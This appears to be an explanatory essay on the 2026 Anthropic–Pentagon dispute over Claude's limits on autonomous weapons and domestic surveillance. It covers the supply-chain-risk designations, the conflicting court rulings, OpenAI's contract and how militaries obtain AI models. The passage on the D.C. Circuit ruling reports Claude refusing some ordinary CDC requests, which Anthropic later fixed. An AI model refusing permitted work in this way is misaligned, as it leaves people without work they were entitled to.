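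In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

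Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He also pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

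On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the negotiations.

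Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 pace. The designation put much more revenue at risk because other customers might also leave. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of American lawsuits.

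Government lawyers later described a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told a court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### The arguments on each side

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit, and its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. In its public statement, Anthropic supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepted that democracies might one day need fully autonomous ones, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. It said today's models were too unreliable for this, and that the Pentagon had turned down its offer of joint research to improve them.

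On surveillance, Anthropic thought a promise to act lawfully was not enough, because lawmakers hadn't anticipated how AI could be used to analyze personal data. An agency can often buy phone location records from a data broker without a warrant. One record reveals little, but a model could combine millions of them with other data to show who attended a protest, visited a clinic or met a journalist.

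DW reported that the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance. Its main argument was about who should decide. Voters can't remove Amodei, and if every supplier added its own limits, what the armed forces could do would depend partly on which software they had bought. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

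Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, makes the practical case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that suppliers create uncertainty for commanders when they reserve control over lawful uses of essential software, even if they never intend sabotage.

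Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He argued that nobody would have time for that call if a hundred drones were approaching a ship. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working.

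Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. There is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it. Michael's first example is more persuasive, because a limit that requires a phone call is unworkable in combat. But the two sides could have written an exception for defence against incoming weapons into the contract.

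Anthropic's limits also protected Americans less than the public debate implied, because the company couldn't see violations and had to rely on the Pentagon to follow them. The limits still had some value, since a whistleblower or an officer who received an improper order could have pointed to the contract.

The Pentagon was entitled to decide that Anthropic was the wrong supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another one. It is less clear whether the government could also declare the company a security risk.

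### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two laws Hegseth relied on have different rules for judicial review. The laws also define a supply chain risk differently.

The first, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation made under this law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing before the designation, and had no basis for calling it a likely saboteur.

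Lin had strong evidence for doubting the government's explanation. Its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a back door, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hidden. Michael's friendly email also fits badly with a memo he wrote two days earlier calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Government agencies, reportedly including the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA), later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the White House's restrictions.

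Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under it. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. On 25 September, it ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

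The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this applies even if the person has no bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had already stopped some government users. In 2025, for instance, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

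Anthropic had argued that it couldn't alter a model the Pentagon already had. The court's majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic would shape each one through training. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

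Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, the law did not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked.

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, which requires an adversary. But the judges disagree about motive, since Lin thought the government was making an example of a critic, while Katsas and Rao thought it was a customer protecting itself from an unreliable supplier.

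The phrase "any person" in the 2018 law supports the majority's reading, but the surrounding verbs support Henderson's. The majority's reading is worrying, though, because almost every software supplier can decline to provide the next version or enforce its licence. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that agencies could use the law to pressure contractors into giving up ordinary contract terms. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised much the same concern.

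On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request a week later (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

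The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases. The second designation will continue to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems unless the full court reverses this panel's ruling too.

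### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It asked the department to offer the same terms to other developers and said it opposed Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes parts of the contract and claims that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

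| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Many national security uses, with some prohibitions | All lawful purposes, with some prohibitions |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits directing them where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Prohibits mass surveillance | Prohibits deliberate domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
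| Technical control | None once the Pentagon has the model | Runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own filters |
| Developer's staff | No view of the Pentagon's prompts | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance |

OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker as written. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban outright weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. OpenAI says the contract ties the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change later, but that helps only where today's policy already requires human control.

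OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run in the cloud, not on the weapons. This would prevent them from controlling a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data centre could still send target coordinates to a drone with a good connection.

The first version of the surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI negotiated the stronger wording on 2 March. The clause now covers data the government buys, which was one of Anthropic's main concerns. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still exempt information about Americans that the Pentagon collects while watching foreigners. OpenAI says the department also confirmed that the NSA and similar agencies won't use its services without a new agreement, but neither of the two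 clauses it published that day mentions those agencies.

The Intercept (2026) called OpenAI's explanations muddled. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes observers who suspected that OpenAI's safeguards must be weak, since Hegseth had just refused similar limits from Anthropic. That suspicion was reasonable, but technical control also matters. Anthropic had firmer prohibitions but no way to check compliance. If OpenAI's filters and staff work as the company describes, it could notice some violations that Anthropic would have missed.

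The September ruling makes this control less secure. A company that runs its own filters in the Pentagon's cloud has more power to "deny" the function of its model than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but under the majority's reading, the government might then call OpenAI a supply chain risk as well.

### Why the line leaks

Google once tried to use a technology's purpose to decide whether to build it. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, the company promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

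Google dropped both promises in February 2025. Its new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. In the post announcing them, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI. Human Rights Watch criticised the change. By December, Gemini had become the first model on GenAI.mil.

The old promise would have been hard to apply to Gemini because a general model has no principal purpose. The same model can summarise a drone pilot's report or a sales report. But the promise gave Google's employees a definite commitment to hold the company to, and the new principles leave more to executives' judgement.

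Armies also buy the same models as everyone else. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding about a dozen Chinese army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. In February of that year, the state arms manufacturer Norinco had shown the P60, a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the army wouldn't need the company's permission to use its models.

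American open-weight models can also reach foreign militaries. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it. Militaries can also use hosted models through intermediaries. For example, a Chinese software company with access to GPT could use it to write code for both civilian customers and the army.

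A cloud company that can close a military customer's account may still learn from newspapers how that customer uses its services. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibited the mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the story. On 25 September it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

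Microsoft's other contracts with the ministry continued, and Israel could not punish the company the way the Pentagon could. The case shows that a supplier can stop one military use without dropping the customer. According to the *Guardian*'s sources, though, the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August story, before the company refused.

Developers have more trouble finding out how a military uses their models when a contractor supplies them. Some military users got Claude through Palantir, so Anthropic had to ask Palantir how they were using it. A developer can require resellers to pass on its restrictions and disclose which armed forces use the model, but it can't expect them to describe secret operations.

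### One translation tool, two customers

Suppose a developer sells a tool that translates and summarises documents. The interior ministry of a Gulf monarchy wants to use it on messages in Bengali, Nepali and Malayalam that police have collected from migrant workers. An army intelligence unit in a European democracy wants to use it on Russian military documents.

Each customer receives 100,000 documents a day and employs 50 translators, who can each read 200. Together they can read 10,000, or a tenth of the total, but the tool lets them search everything. The product and the gain are the same for each customer, so the decision depends on the five differences.

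| | Interior ministry | Army intelligence unit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake | Police arrest workers for planning a strike or insulting the ruler | A wrong translation leads to a missed warning or an attack on the wrong place |
| What the developer sees | Requests and logs, if it hosts the tool | Probably nothing |
| Who sets the limits | The contract, which the ruler can override | Parliament, the courts and the contract |
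| Power to punish a refusal | The state can cancel other contracts or withhold investment | Little, because the developer is foreign |
| American law | No specific military control | Few obstacles for an ally, unless the tool becomes part of a weapon |

The ministry's request is the more dangerous one, although it is civilian and easier to monitor. The documents are about people who live under the ministry's power and can't challenge how it uses the information. If the tool wrongly reports that a worker called for violence, an officer may treat the summary as evidence, and the worker may never see the translation. Even an accurate translation could send him to prison for organising a strike. Monitoring would only show the developer how its tool was helping the police.

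A serious mistake by the army could kill more people at once than a mistake by a commercial customer. But an analyst can compare a summary with the original document before anyone acts on it. The people who wrote the documents belong to a foreign army that is trying to keep its plans secret, and understanding those plans better may also prevent a war.

The developer should refuse to sell to the ministry's police. It could still sell the tool to the office that issues residence permits, on a separate account that accepts only application forms. This would give workers forms in their own language while helping the police very little.

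A developer can sell a European army a model for reading foreign military documents, on condition that an analyst checks the original document before any attack. The developer probably couldn't verify that these checks happen, so it should first find out whether a parliamentary committee or another independent body can inspect the work of the unit using the model. It should refuse to sell the same model to the Chinese army, mainly because the two armies are on rival sides, and to the Chinese police because of how they treat critics.

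The army's request could also become the more dangerous one. Unit 8200 belongs to the army of a country that holds elections, but Palestinians in the occupied territories can't vote in them. A unit that reads the private messages of people under military occupation does much the same work as the Gulf police. If the European army later wanted to use the tool on its own citizens' messages, or to pick people for attack from the summaries alone, the developer should treat that as a new request and refuse it.
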